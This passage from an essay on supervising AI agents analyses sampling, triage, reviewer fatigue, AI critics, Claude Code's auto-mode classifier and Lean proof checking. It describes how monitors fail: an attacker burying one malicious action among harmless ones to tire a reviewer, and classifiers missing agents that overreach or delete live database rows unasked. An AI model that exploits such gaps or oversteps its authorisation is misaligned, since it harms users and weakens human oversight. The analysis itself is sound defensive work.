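That conclusion is tentative, because each task had only about five responses in each of two surveys and nobody had to delegate anything. Attitudes have also changed since 2019. For example, some Claude Code users now turn off permission prompts. But a user who considers only how often an agent fails could give it the same freedom with a customer database as with a draft memo.

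People and AI often do worse together than the better of the two would alone, partly because people misjudge when to defer. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyzed 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone.

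An example shows how both can be true. Suppose a person is right 80% of the time and the AI 90%. If they make their mistakes independently, at least one of them is right 98% of the time, so a person who always knew which answer to believe would be right that often. Someone who can't tell and picks at random would be right 85% of the time, which is better than working alone but worse than accepting all the AI's answers.

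People and AI together tended to do better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI. When the AI was more accurate, adding a person tended to make the results worse. Combinations also did better at creating content than at making decisions, though far fewer experiments tested content creation.

The meta-analysis measured average performance, so it doesn't imply that a company should remove its reviewers whenever an AI is more accurate than they are. A reviewer may be there to prevent a few very expensive errors. Nearly all of the experiments also predate AI agents, and in many of them people gave an opinion on every case. A reviewer who intervenes only after finding a failing test has a better reason to overrule the AI than a participant who just disagrees with it.

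### Training, descriptions and displayed confidence

General training in how to use AI may not help people recognize its limits. In the consulting experiment, some of the consultants with GPT-4 were also taught how to write good instructions for it. On the task where GPT-4 tended to fail, roughly 60% of this group reached the right answer, compared with 70% of those who had GPT-4 but not the training. The trained group may have become more confident in GPT-4 without learning where it fails.

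Feedback on specific errors looks more promising, since it may have helped the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* fix more silent defects. It could also correct people's estimates of their own ability. For instance, reviewers could write down how sure they are that they can do a task correctly, then compare these predictions with their results.

Developers can also tell users where an AI fails. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes short descriptions of how an AI performs on particular groups of cases. A coding agent's description might warn that it often mishandles partial refunds. A similar description would have helped the player who discovered the small circles only after several losses. This works only for failures that the developer has found and can describe simply, and the developer has to update the description with each new version of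 the AI.

An AI can also display its confidence in each answer. To be useful for delegation, this confidence has to be calibrated, meaning that answers given with 95% confidence are right about 95% of the time. It also has to differ between more and less reliable outputs. The agent in the earlier example could report 97.4% confidence in every output and be perfectly calibrated, but the team couldn't tell from this which outputs to check. If it reported 99.5% for the routine edits and 89% for the database changes, the team could apply the checking rule directly.

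The evidence on whether displaying an AI's confidence helps in practice is mixed. It seemed to help with the beer reviews in the 2020 study of explanations, where people who saw the AI's answer and its confidence did better than either people or the AI alone. But across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analyzed, displaying confidence made no significant difference to how well people and AI did together. Confidence might help more if people didn't have to interpret it, for example if an agent automatically passed its least certain cases to a person, as the AI did in Fügener and colleagues' experiment.

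Users can also misjudge an agent's work on a whole task by looking at its confidence in each step. If an agent is 98% sure of each of 20 steps, and errors in different steps are independent, it has only a 67% chance of getting them all right. A user who sees 98% for every step may accept the finished work without reading it, although a 33% chance of error would justify a $20 check even if an undetected error cost only $200.

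## How to spend a limited amount of checking

On a busy day, a reviewer may have 60 items worth checking and time for only 20. Checking the 20 riskiest prevents more damage than checking 20 at random, but a random sample lets the reviewer estimate how often the AI fails, including on the 40 unchecked items.

### Random sampling

In a random sample, every output has the same chance of selection. Each check finds an error with probability p × h, so n checks all find nothing with probability (1 − p × h)^n. Therefore:

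**Chance of finding at least one error = 1 − (1 − p × h)^n**

If 1% of outputs are wrong, the formula gives these results:

| Outputs checked (n) | Reviewer catches every error | Reviewer catches half |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 22% |
| 100 | 63% | 39% |
| 300 | 95% | 78% |
| 600 | 99.8% | 95% |

A reviewer who catches half of the errors has to check twice as many items for the same chance of finding one.

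The formula also explains the earlier rule that if n checks find no errors, the error rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. If the error rate were 1%, 300 careful checks would find no errors only about 5% of the time. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is close to −3. This bound holds only if the reviewer catches every error. If they catch only a share h of the errors, the bound rises to 3/(n × h). After 300 checks that find no errors, it is 2% for a reviewer who catches half of the errors and 6.7% for one who catches 15%.

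The bound hardly depends on how many outputs the sample came from, as long as there are many more outputs than checks. Three hundred checks that find no errors give the same 1% bound for a batch of 10,000 outputs as for a million. This makes sampling attractive when volume grows faster than review capacity, but in a batch of a million, a 1% bound would still allow up to 10,000 errors.

Sampling measures how well a process works but does almost nothing about errors in the items nobody sampled. If an agent produces 10,000 outputs and 1% are wrong, 300 perfect checks find about three of the 100 errors, and the other 97 or so go through. If only one of the 10,000 outputs would wipe out a customer database, the sample has a 3% chance of including it.

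A team can prevent more errors by holding back the whole batch until someone has checked the sample, as factories do when they accept or reject a shipment. If the sample contains too many errors, the agent redoes the batch or people check all of it. This works for a batch that can wait a day, such as 10,000 product descriptions. It stops widespread faults, but a rare one will usually still get through.

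Teams also have to keep sampling, because a new version of the AI can behave differently. Suppose a team checks 10 of an agent's 200 daily outputs and catches half of the errors in them. An update then raises the error rate to 5%. On average, the team now finds one error per 40 checks, so it takes four days to find the first. By then the agent has produced 800 outputs, about 40 of them wrong.

### Choosing the riskiest items

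Triage means sorting outputs by how much each one needs a check. When time is the limit, a reviewer can rank them by the loss that each minute of checking prevents:

**Loss prevented per minute = p × h × L / t**

Here L is the loss from an undetected error and t is the number of minutes a check takes. The reviewer starts at the top of the list and stops when the time runs out. In this made-up example, the reviewer catches half of the errors:

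| Output | Error rate | Loss from an undetected error | Minutes per check | Loss prevented per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion of old customer records | 1% | $50,000 | 10 | $25.00 |
| Price change on a website | 5% | $400 | 4 | $2.50 |
| Internal memo | 10% | $50 | 5 | $0.50 |

The deletion comes first even though the agent rarely gets it wrong. If a tested backup limited the loss to $500, checking the deletion would prevent only 25 cents of damage per minute, and it would drop to the bottom of the list. Making an action reversible can therefore free up more review time than hiring another reviewer, because it reduces the possible loss from every similar action later.

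A failed test, an unfamiliar kind of task or low confidence from the AI all suggest a higher error rate, p. Nobody knows p yet for a new kind of task, so the first few checks also help the team decide how many more it needs. That makes them worth more than the formula implies.

Triage misses errors in outputs that the team wrongly considers safe, because those outputs never reach a reviewer. Someone who can check 20 items a day might therefore spend 16 checks on the riskiest items and four on a random sample of the rest. At four random checks a day, it would take 75 working days to complete the 300 error-free checks needed to indicate that the error rate among the rest is below 1%.

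A reviewer can also choose which steps of a long run to check first. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced the errors in 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the log contradicted the error before the failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

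So a reviewer who has time to read only part of a log should probably start with the early decisions and look for observations that conflict with the agent's later claims. This advice is tentative because a language model did the tracing, and Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs. If the logs of successful runs contain just as many apparent contradictions, looking for them would mostly produce false alarms.

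### When sending more to a person makes things worse

An agent that runs commands must wait for an answer on each risky action. Software called a guard can allow the action or escalate it to a person for a decision. Turan (2026) argues in *Oversight Has a Capacity* that a guard can escalate too much, because every request uses some of the reviewer's attention.

Turan labeled 125 possible actions of a coding agent as safe (42), in need of approval (52) or forbidden (31). Most were deliberately hard to judge. Some were disguised harmful commands, and others looked alarming but only deleted files the agent could easily recreate. A guard used simple rules and a language model to give each action a risk score, and escalated those at or above a threshold.

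To compare thresholds, Turan set penalties of 50 points for allowing a forbidden action, 5 for allowing one that needed approval, and 1 for escalating a safe or forbidden action to a person. With a reviewer who never errs, escalating almost everything gave the lowest penalty. This is unsurprising given these penalties, since allowing all 125 actions would average 14.5 points per action and escalating all of them about 0.6. A guard could allow a far larger share of ordinary commands, because most of them are safe.

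Turan also reports that reviewers agree only moderately on what is risky. The reviewers were three personas of a language model: one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their agreement was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means complete agreement. The pragmatic persona called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. The instructions asked for different attitudes to risk, so some disagreement was built in, and we can't tell from this result how often real engineers would disagree.

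The tiring reviewer is a simulation too. In Turan's model, the reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of requests passes a capacity, C. After that, the detection rate falls by 2 percentage points per request until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches 60% of dangerous actions at the 45th request and only 20% from the 65th on. Turan ran this model on the guard's real risk scores:

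| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety is highest when the guard escalates only some actions, because each extra request makes the reviewer worse at judging later ones. Suppose the reviewer is already past capacity and 15 more dangerous actions will arrive while the reviewer's attention is still falling. If one extra request lowers the chance of catching each of them by 2 percentage points, the reviewer will catch 0.3 fewer on average. Escalating an action is then worthwhile only if there is more than a 30% chance that it is dangerous and the reviewer stops it. The guard therefore does better if it allows the least risky actions without review, even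 though a few of them will turn out to be harmful.

This result depends on the order of the requests. Detection in the model depends only on how many requests came before, so if the reviewer could check the riskiest actions first, low-risk ones at the end wouldn't make the risky ones harder to catch. A reviewer can sort a queue of pull requests this way, but can't do so when an agent is waiting for permission to run its next command. The model also leaves out breaks, which would let the reviewer recover.

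Turan presents the peak as a reason to study real reviewers, not as a finding about them. The testers in Anthropic's experiment are the nearest comparison. Their detection rate also fell over a session, but it started at only about 17%, while Turan's fresh reviewer starts at 100%. If real reviewers are more like those testers, there may still be a peak, but most dangerous actions would get through whatever the guard's threshold.

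An attacker could exploit a reviewer's fatigue by burying one malicious action among many harmless ones. In a simulation with a capacity of 25, a guard that escalated 88% of routine actions let the attack succeed 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A guard that escalated 26% tired the reviewer less, and the attack failed until there were about 100 harmless actions. But the attack's success rate can be zero only if the guard always escalates the malicious action, which a more permissive guard is less likely to do.

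### How much review a reliability target requires

A team that escalates only some cases needs to know how many people must see before the results are reliable enough. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, calculated this for 16 AI systems that audited medical records. Each system answered 750 questions, such as whether a patient in intensive care had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and stated its confidence in each answer. The proposed policy accepts answers above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to a clinician. Its reliability is:

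**Reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × b**

In this formula, c is the share of answers accepted without review, a is the accuracy of those answers, and b is the share of the remaining cases that the clinician gets right.

Two of the systems, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4, were almost equally accurate on their own but needed very different amounts of review to meet a reliability target of 76%. The accuracy of the unreviewed answers in this table follows from the formula:

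| | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without any review | 72.5% | 72.8% |
| Share of answers sent to a clinician | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| Accuracy of the answers accepted without review | about 84% | about 78% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 85.6% | 82.8% |

Sonnet 5 needed less review because its confidence better distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet 5 was more confident in the right one about 68% of the time and GPT-5.4 about 60%, while chance would give 50%. Across the 16 systems, accuracy was practically unrelated to how well confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones, so a team can't choose a system that is easy to supervise by its accuracy.

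Both systems ended up well above 76% because Chatrath and colleagues guarded against lucky results. They chose each threshold on half of the cases, aiming 5 points above the target, and tested it on the other half. A system passed only if the lower end of its confidence range was at least 76%. GLM-5.2 would have needed review for 10.9% of its answers and had an estimated reliability of 76.2%, but it failed because the lower end of its range was 72.5%. Across all targets, 95% of policies passed with the 5-point margin and 46% passed without it.

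The review percentages for any single target are rough because some systems use only a few confidence values. Gemini 3.1 Pro used five, and it could meet the target only if clinicians reviewed every case. Qwen-3.7-Plus needed review for 61.9% of its answers and MiniMax-M3 for 33.9%, although the two were equally accurate and Qwen's confidence was the better guide. Qwen had no threshold close to the target, so it overshot the target by 11 points.

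The study's weak point is that it included no clinicians. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that clinicians would get 90% of the cases they reviewed right. The real figure could be lower, because the cases the AI is least sure of may also be harder for people, and a clinician who sees the AI's wrong answer may adopt it, as many of the radiologists in the earlier mammography experiment did. Sonnet 5 could still meet the target if clinicians were right 68% of the time, but GPT-5.4 would need 81%.

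The assumption that clinicians are right 90% of the time also limits what triage can achieve. If the AI does worse than that even on its most confident answers, no policy can exceed 90%. To reach a target of 85%, clinicians had to review more than 90% of cases with every system. A hospital would probably want audits more reliable than 76%, so these systems would save it little review time.

### A randomized trial of triage in breast screening

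The strongest test of triage at high volume used real reviewers in Swedish breast screening, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram and most of the women are healthy. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could identify which scans need a second reader. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to AI-supported screening or the usual two readers between April 2021 and December 2022.

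The AI system scored each scan in its group from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan scored 9 or lower, and two read each scan scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the group. Radiologists saw the score as they read, and at the end they switched on marks that highlighted suspicious spots.

The trial's main measure was the number of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, published those results:

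| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but this difference could be due to chance (ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had set out to show that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher, and the result meets that standard because the confidence interval extends only to 18% higher.

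Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, while the rates imply about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 with AI and 93 without). Many of the additional cancers may therefore be ones that the next screening would have caught anyway, or that would never have harmed the woman. Screening with AI didn't find more low-grade cancers still confined to the milk ducts, which are the least likely to become dangerous. This is some evidence against the second explanation, but one round of screening isn't enough to settle the question. AJMC (2026), a health care news outlet, also lists the single round as a limitation of the trial and notes that less experienced radiologists might get different results.

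We can't attribute the extra cancers found to triage alone, because the AI also marked suspicious spots and displayed its score. Hernström and colleagues showed radiologists the scores in the hope that a high score would make them more alert and a low one would make them less inclined to raise a false alarm. Triage may also have helped, because people are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, and sorting the scans creates a small group in which cancer is much more common.

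The radiologists didn't always defer to the AI either. They were told to call back women whose scans scored in roughly the top 1%, except for obvious false positives, but they called back only 39% of these women.

An engineering team can't expect the same results from triaging an agent's work. At least one radiologist still read every scan in the trial, so a design like this can at most halve the number of readings. The software company that He and colleagues studied coped with the growth in pull requests partly by letting through much more code that no human had read.

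Mammograms are also unusually uniform. Each is a standard set of images read to answer one main question, and the AI's developers had calibrated its score to put about a tenth of scans in each risk group. An agent may fix a typo, rewrite a payment system and email a customer in the same morning, and a single risk score for all three is much harder to calibrate.

Finally, a radiologist sees the same image as the AI and can form an opinion without it, whereas a pull request reviewer has to judge what the agent wrote. Cancers missed by screening also usually become apparent later, so the researchers could count them in a national health system that records diagnoses, but nobody keeps a similar register of silent defects in software.

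### Planting known errors

A team usually doesn't know its detection rate, because nobody records the errors that reviewers miss. Without that rate, the sampling formulas are of limited use. The team can measure it by planting errors, as airports do with threat image projection. Software inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag, records whether the screener reports it, and then reveals that it was a test.

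Suppose a team plants 50 errors among 1,000 real outputs and the reviewer catches 30 of them, a detection rate of about 60%. If the reviewer also found nine real errors, there were probably about 9 / 0.6 = 15 in total, so about six got through. This estimate is rough, since catching 30 out of 50 is consistent with a true detection rate from 45% to 74%.

Planted errors may also keep reviewers attentive, because reviewers in this example see an error in about one item out of 16 instead of one in 67. The short bursts of frequent targets made searchers more alert, which supports this idea, but they also led to more false alarms. A team should therefore count how many correct outputs its reviewers reject.

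Planting errors also makes it much cheaper to pay workers to check carefully. In the earlier example, a careful check costs the worker $1 and finds 60% of errors. If one task in 20 contains a planted error, a bonus of $33 for each one caught gives a careful worker an average of about $1 per task, however rarely the AI fails. Without planted errors, rewarding correct answers would cost $1,666 per task if the AI errs in 0.1% of tasks. The employer has to deduct something for false alarms, or the worker could earn every bonus by rejecting everything.

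This method works only if the planted errors resemble the real ones. If a team plants obvious crashes while its agent makes silent mistakes with refunds, the measured detection rate will be far higher than the rate for real errors. Reviewers may also learn to recognize the planted errors and look only for those. Good imitations take skill to write, and someone has to reject every one, because a planted bug that reaches customers can do the same harm as any other bug. Dangerous commands are easier to imitate safely, because software can display a command without running it, as in Anthropic's experiment.

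### Many quick judgments or fewer careful ones

AI developers face a similar choice when they train models. People judge a model's outputs, for example by choosing the better of two answers, and training makes the outputs they prefer more likely. A developer with a fixed budget can buy many quick judgments or fewer careful ones.

Combining quick judgments works well if their mistakes are independent. Suppose a one-minute judgment is right 70% of the time and a ten-minute judgment 90% of the time. A majority vote of nine people who each spend a minute is also right 90% of the time, and takes one minute less in total. But if all nine skim the billing function and overlook the refunds, they will all be wrong, and adding thousands of reviewers who do the same won't help. Training on their judgments would then reward code that looks right, which could make the model's remaining errors harder for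 reviewers to find.

*Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, an essay on supervising capable AI systems, argues that the main obstacle is often the amount of human time that oversight takes. Its central case is an AI that takes a great many actions, any one of which people could understand if they spent long enough on it. Oversight then depends on how much human time the developer can spend on each action. Researchers often discuss a different case, in which actions are so subtle that no person could ever understand them.

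The time people can spend on each judgment depends partly on how many judgments a model needs to learn from. With 10,000 hours of human time, a developer that needs 100,000 judgments can spend six minutes on each. If a more capable model could learn as much from 1,000 judgments, each could take ten hours, enough to run the code, read its history and consult a specialist. The essay suggests that developers of very capable models may do best by collecting far fewer judgments than they do today and spending more time on each, but it treats this as an open question and calls for research on the tradeoff.

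Judgments that take ten hours may also arrive too late. The essay distinguishes this problem from having too few judgments. Adding reviewers fixes a shortage, but each judgment still takes ten hours. Training can sometimes wait that long, although training on a model's latest outputs works less well when judgments lag. An agent that needs permission for its next command would sit idle for ten hours.

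## Having machines do the checking

Another AI system can check an agent's next command within seconds, at any hour, so the agent doesn't have to wait for a person. How much work this saves people depends on whether a person still makes the final decision. An AI critic comments on an output, and a person still accepts or rejects it. A classifier allows or blocks an action by itself. Proof-checking software, which isn't a language model, applies fixed rules to each step of a mathematical argument, but a person still has to decide whether the argument proves the right thing.

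### When people see only what a machine flags

Take the earlier team that received 1,000 outputs, 20 of them wrong. It read half of them, caught 40% of the errors in that half, and let 16 errors through. Suppose it now has a critic that reads everything and flags 80% of the wrong outputs and 5% of the correct ones:

| | Wrong outputs | Correct outputs |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 16 | 49 |
| **Not flagged** | 4 | 931 |

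If people read only the flagged outputs, they read 65 instead of 500, and a quarter of those are wrong. Because errors are common and there is little to read, they might catch 60% of the errors in those outputs, as they did when the team was small. They would then catch about 10 errors and let about 10 through, which is better than before, while doing an eighth of the reading.

But however carefully they read, they can't catch the four errors that the critic missed. If d is the share of errors the critic flags and h is the share of those that the reviewer catches, then:

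**Undetected errors = N × p × (1 − d × h)**

The team's detection rate can now be no higher than the critic's. False alarms matter too. If the critic flagged 20% of correct outputs instead of 5%, people would have to read 212 outputs to see the same 16 errors. Only one in 13 of those outputs would be wrong, and people's attention might fall again.

The team could avoid the ceiling by reading everything alongside the critic's comments. But people may look less closely at whatever the critic didn't comment on, as the students in Skitka's flight experiment missed many of the events their aid didn't announce.

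A summary can hide even more than a list of flags. If an AI system overlooks the refunds in the billing function, it will either leave them out of its summary or write that the code handles them. Someone who reads only the summary has nothing to compare it with.

### Critics that help a reviewer

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) described an early OpenAI critic, usually called CriticGPT. They used human feedback to train language models to write comments on problems in code. On code with errors that language models had made in normal use, evaluators preferred the critic's comments to human ones in 63% of cases. The critics also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, which is a more direct test because evaluators can prefer a comment for being better written. The critics found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that had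 a "flawless" rating, even though most of those tasks didn't involve code.

The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could lead a reviewer to change code that already worked. Contractors who worked with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer false ones. So the people in these teams seem to have helped mainly by rejecting false alarms, and a company that counts such a team as two independent checks would overestimate it.

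CriticGPT is now mainly of historical interest, since the models that write code and those that check it have both improved a great deal. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) gives a newer result, on code that people wrote. The researchers translated 50 theorems from a leading journal into Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and reviewed the translations by hand. They then had Claude Fable 5 look for mistakes, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5 again.

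The AI critics found mistakes in 11 of the 50 translations. For another seven, they found that the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, that the theorem needed to be true. In total, they found real problems with 18 of the 50 theorems after specialists had finished checking. The researchers confirmed these findings themselves, but the counts don't show how many false alarms they also had to read.

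It's harder to tell how much AI critics contribute in ordinary software development. The flat revert rate at the company that He and colleagues studied is consistent with useful AI reviews, but nobody there knows how many defects the reviews caught or missed. To find out, the company would need to test the AI reviews on pull requests with known errors, and also count false alarms and the time developers spent on them.

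### Classifiers that replace a reviewer

A classifier saves more human time than a critic because nobody has to read its comments. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes Claude Code's classifier as of March 2026, before it became the default. Some low-risk actions, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project, skip the check. A language model judges the rest in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no, leaning toward blocking, and the second reasons at more length about anything the first flags.

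Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached, meaning that it tried to do something dangerous that went beyond what the user had authorized:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The 17% miss rate amounts to about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee had refused or that were flagged afterward. If the overreaches that went unnoticed are harder to recognize, the classifier's miss rate across all overreaches is higher.

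The second stage lets through some dangerous actions that the first would block, but it prevents many false alarms. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 actions are dangerous. The first stage alone would let through 0.7 of them on average and block about 850 harmless actions. Both stages together would let through 1.7 and block about 40 harmless actions. Removing the second stage would therefore stop one more dangerous action on average but add about 810 false alarms. If each false alarm became a permission prompt, users would soon approve them out of habit.

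In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had permitted the action. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a pull request hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A more capable classifier might still make this mistake, because only the user knows what they meant.

Anthropic says the classifier is a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip the prompts, but arguably worse for people who carefully read every action. Most testers in the company's later experiment weren't reading that carefully.

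### Why the comparison of real sessions is weak

Anthropic also compared manual approval with automatic screening in real use, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded how harmful the agent's actions were and how explicitly the user had asked for them. The agent caused serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the automatically screened ones.

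These sessions were not randomly assigned to one kind of approval or another. Before August, people had to opt in to the classifier, and those who did may have been more careful or worked on safer projects. But if people used the classifier for long, ambitious tasks, it may have prevented more harm than the figures show.

The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose that each kind of approval had 100,000 sessions and that serious harm occurred in 63 of each, so that neither was safer:

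| | Manual approval | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Sessions with serious harm | 63 | 63 |
| Flagged sessions, including all of the above | 1,000 | 2,625 |
| **Serious harm among flagged sessions** | **6.3%** | **2.4%** |

These made-up numbers reproduce Anthropic's result only because the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in the second group. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions of each kind there were or what share of them it flagged, so readers can't rule out this explanation.

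"Manual" approval may not have involved much human judgment either, because many users had standing rules that approved some commands automatically. Claude Code ignores the broadest of these rules when the classifier is on, so part of the difference may come from the classifier checking commands that nobody checked before. That would be a benefit, but it wouldn't show that the classifier has better judgment than a person who reads the command.

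The grader may also have missed some of the same harms as the classifier if it was a similar model, which would make the automatically screened sessions look too safe. A better test would randomly assign sessions to each kind of approval, follow every session, and have people grade a sample without knowing which group each session came from.

### What a proof checker certifies

Mathematics offers a more reliable kind of machine check. In Lean, a mathematician or an AI system writes both a theorem and its proof as code. Software then checks that each step follows from the rules of logic, the definitions and results already proved, so a faulty argument fails even if it reads well. A proof is complete only if it has no placeholders for missing steps and adds no assumptions of its own.

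However, Lean checks only the theorem that somebody typed in. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as in 10 = 3 + 7. Suppose an AI system produces this code:

```lean
theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (h : 2 < n) (he : Even n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p + q = n :=
  ⟨0, n, Nat.zero_add n⟩
```

The second line states that n is the sum of two whole numbers, p and q, and the third proves it by choosing 0 and n. Lean accepts the proof because it's correct. But Goldbach's conjecture requires p and q to be prime and the code doesn't, so a person has to notice that the theorem isn't the conjecture it's named after.

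That is still far less work than checking a long proof. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes a 199-page paper by an OpenAI model about the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Stating the theorem takes only nine lines of Lean, using the definition of the function from Lean's standard mathematical library. Someone who wants to know only whether the result is true can read those nine lines and let the software check the proof.

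### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The zeta paper was part of the largest test so far of whether experts can keep up with AI-written mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. A mathematician who spent a week on each manuscript would need almost 14 years to read them all.

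Even choosing what to read took a lot of work. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) mentions a guide of about 40 pages that OpenAI published to help people navigate the release. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, went through 30 manuscripts in his field and thought seven were relevant. Only one of the 30 had a formal verification.

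Errors were found quickly. On October 7, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised fourteen others, with changes ranging from repaired proofs to an updated citation. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in advanced mathematics.

The withdrawals illustrate a problem with releasing so many results together. One of the most important manuscripts, a 62-page proof about which equations have solutions in fractions, depends on two other results from the same release. If each of the three has a 90% chance of being correct, independently of the others, the chance that the main result has a sound proof is about 73%.

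Leech and colleagues counted complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results, so most of the release still depended on human readers. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the proofs to be correct or fixable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was most concerned about the results without a Lean proof.

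Alex Townsend of Cornell thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first, so that people could start with a smaller set and concentrate on what the theorems mean. The others could have followed as OpenAI formalized them or as experts found time to check them.

### Checking that the theorem is the right one

On October 10, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, the Xena Project, a blog about Lean, had looked at the 290 results that came with Lean code. It reported that in about 38 of them the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, according to a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user.

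For example, paper 194 claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, a lesser result, though still impressive according to the blog. A reader who sees "Lean code included" could easily assume that the code covers every main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed this. Developers in earlier interviews similarly took passing tests as proof that their code was correct.

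Machine-written statements can also be wrong in less obvious ways. *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes a system that translates whole research papers into Lean. Four experts compared 494 of its formal statements, from 20 papers, with the originals and judged 473 (95.7%) to be faithful. The other 21, which came from seven of the papers, had complete proofs that Lean accepted, so Lean's check did not reveal the errors.

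The experts may have missed some mismatches as well. In the project on theorems from the *Annals*, 11 of 50 statements were still wrong after human review. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* also mentions a public collection of 3,604 formal statements that has already needed 511 fixes of this kind. Even nine lines that are quick to read can take considerable expertise to get right.

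Software can help organize the work. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) presents a tool that separates the question of whether a Lean statement matches the paper from the question of whether its proof is complete. For each theorem in a paper, the tool retrieves a short list of candidates from the Lean code, and a language model judges whether any of them matches. This makes it harder to mistake a proved corollary for a proved conjecture, but the matching still depends on a language model's judgment.

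A correct theorem with a complete Lean proof can still come with a faulty written proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot this wrong proof, which factors the polynomial incorrectly:

**x³ − x² − x + 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1)²**

The original argument used the wrong factors, since at x = 0 the left side is 1 and the right side is −1. When asked to write that argument in Lean, the chatbot instead used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. Lean accepted this proof, but that did not make the original argument correct.

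Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's separate September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In one step, the written version states a stronger estimate than the Lean code proves. In another, the two versions reach different bounds by different methods. The researchers don't claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a solution, and OpenAI considers it possible that its models found two distinct proofs.

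Mathematicians read proofs partly to learn methods they can use elsewhere, and they may build on a step in the written version that nobody has checked. Such an unchecked step matters little to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true.

### Do AI reviewers miss what AI authors get wrong?

Lean's checker doesn't become less accurate as it checks more proofs, and it doesn't make the mistakes that language models make. Critics and classifiers are themselves language models, often from the same company as the system they check. If they learned from similar data, they may miss the errors that system was likely to make.

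Suppose an agent makes 100 errors and two AI reviewers each miss 20 of them. The number that both miss depends on how much their misses overlap:

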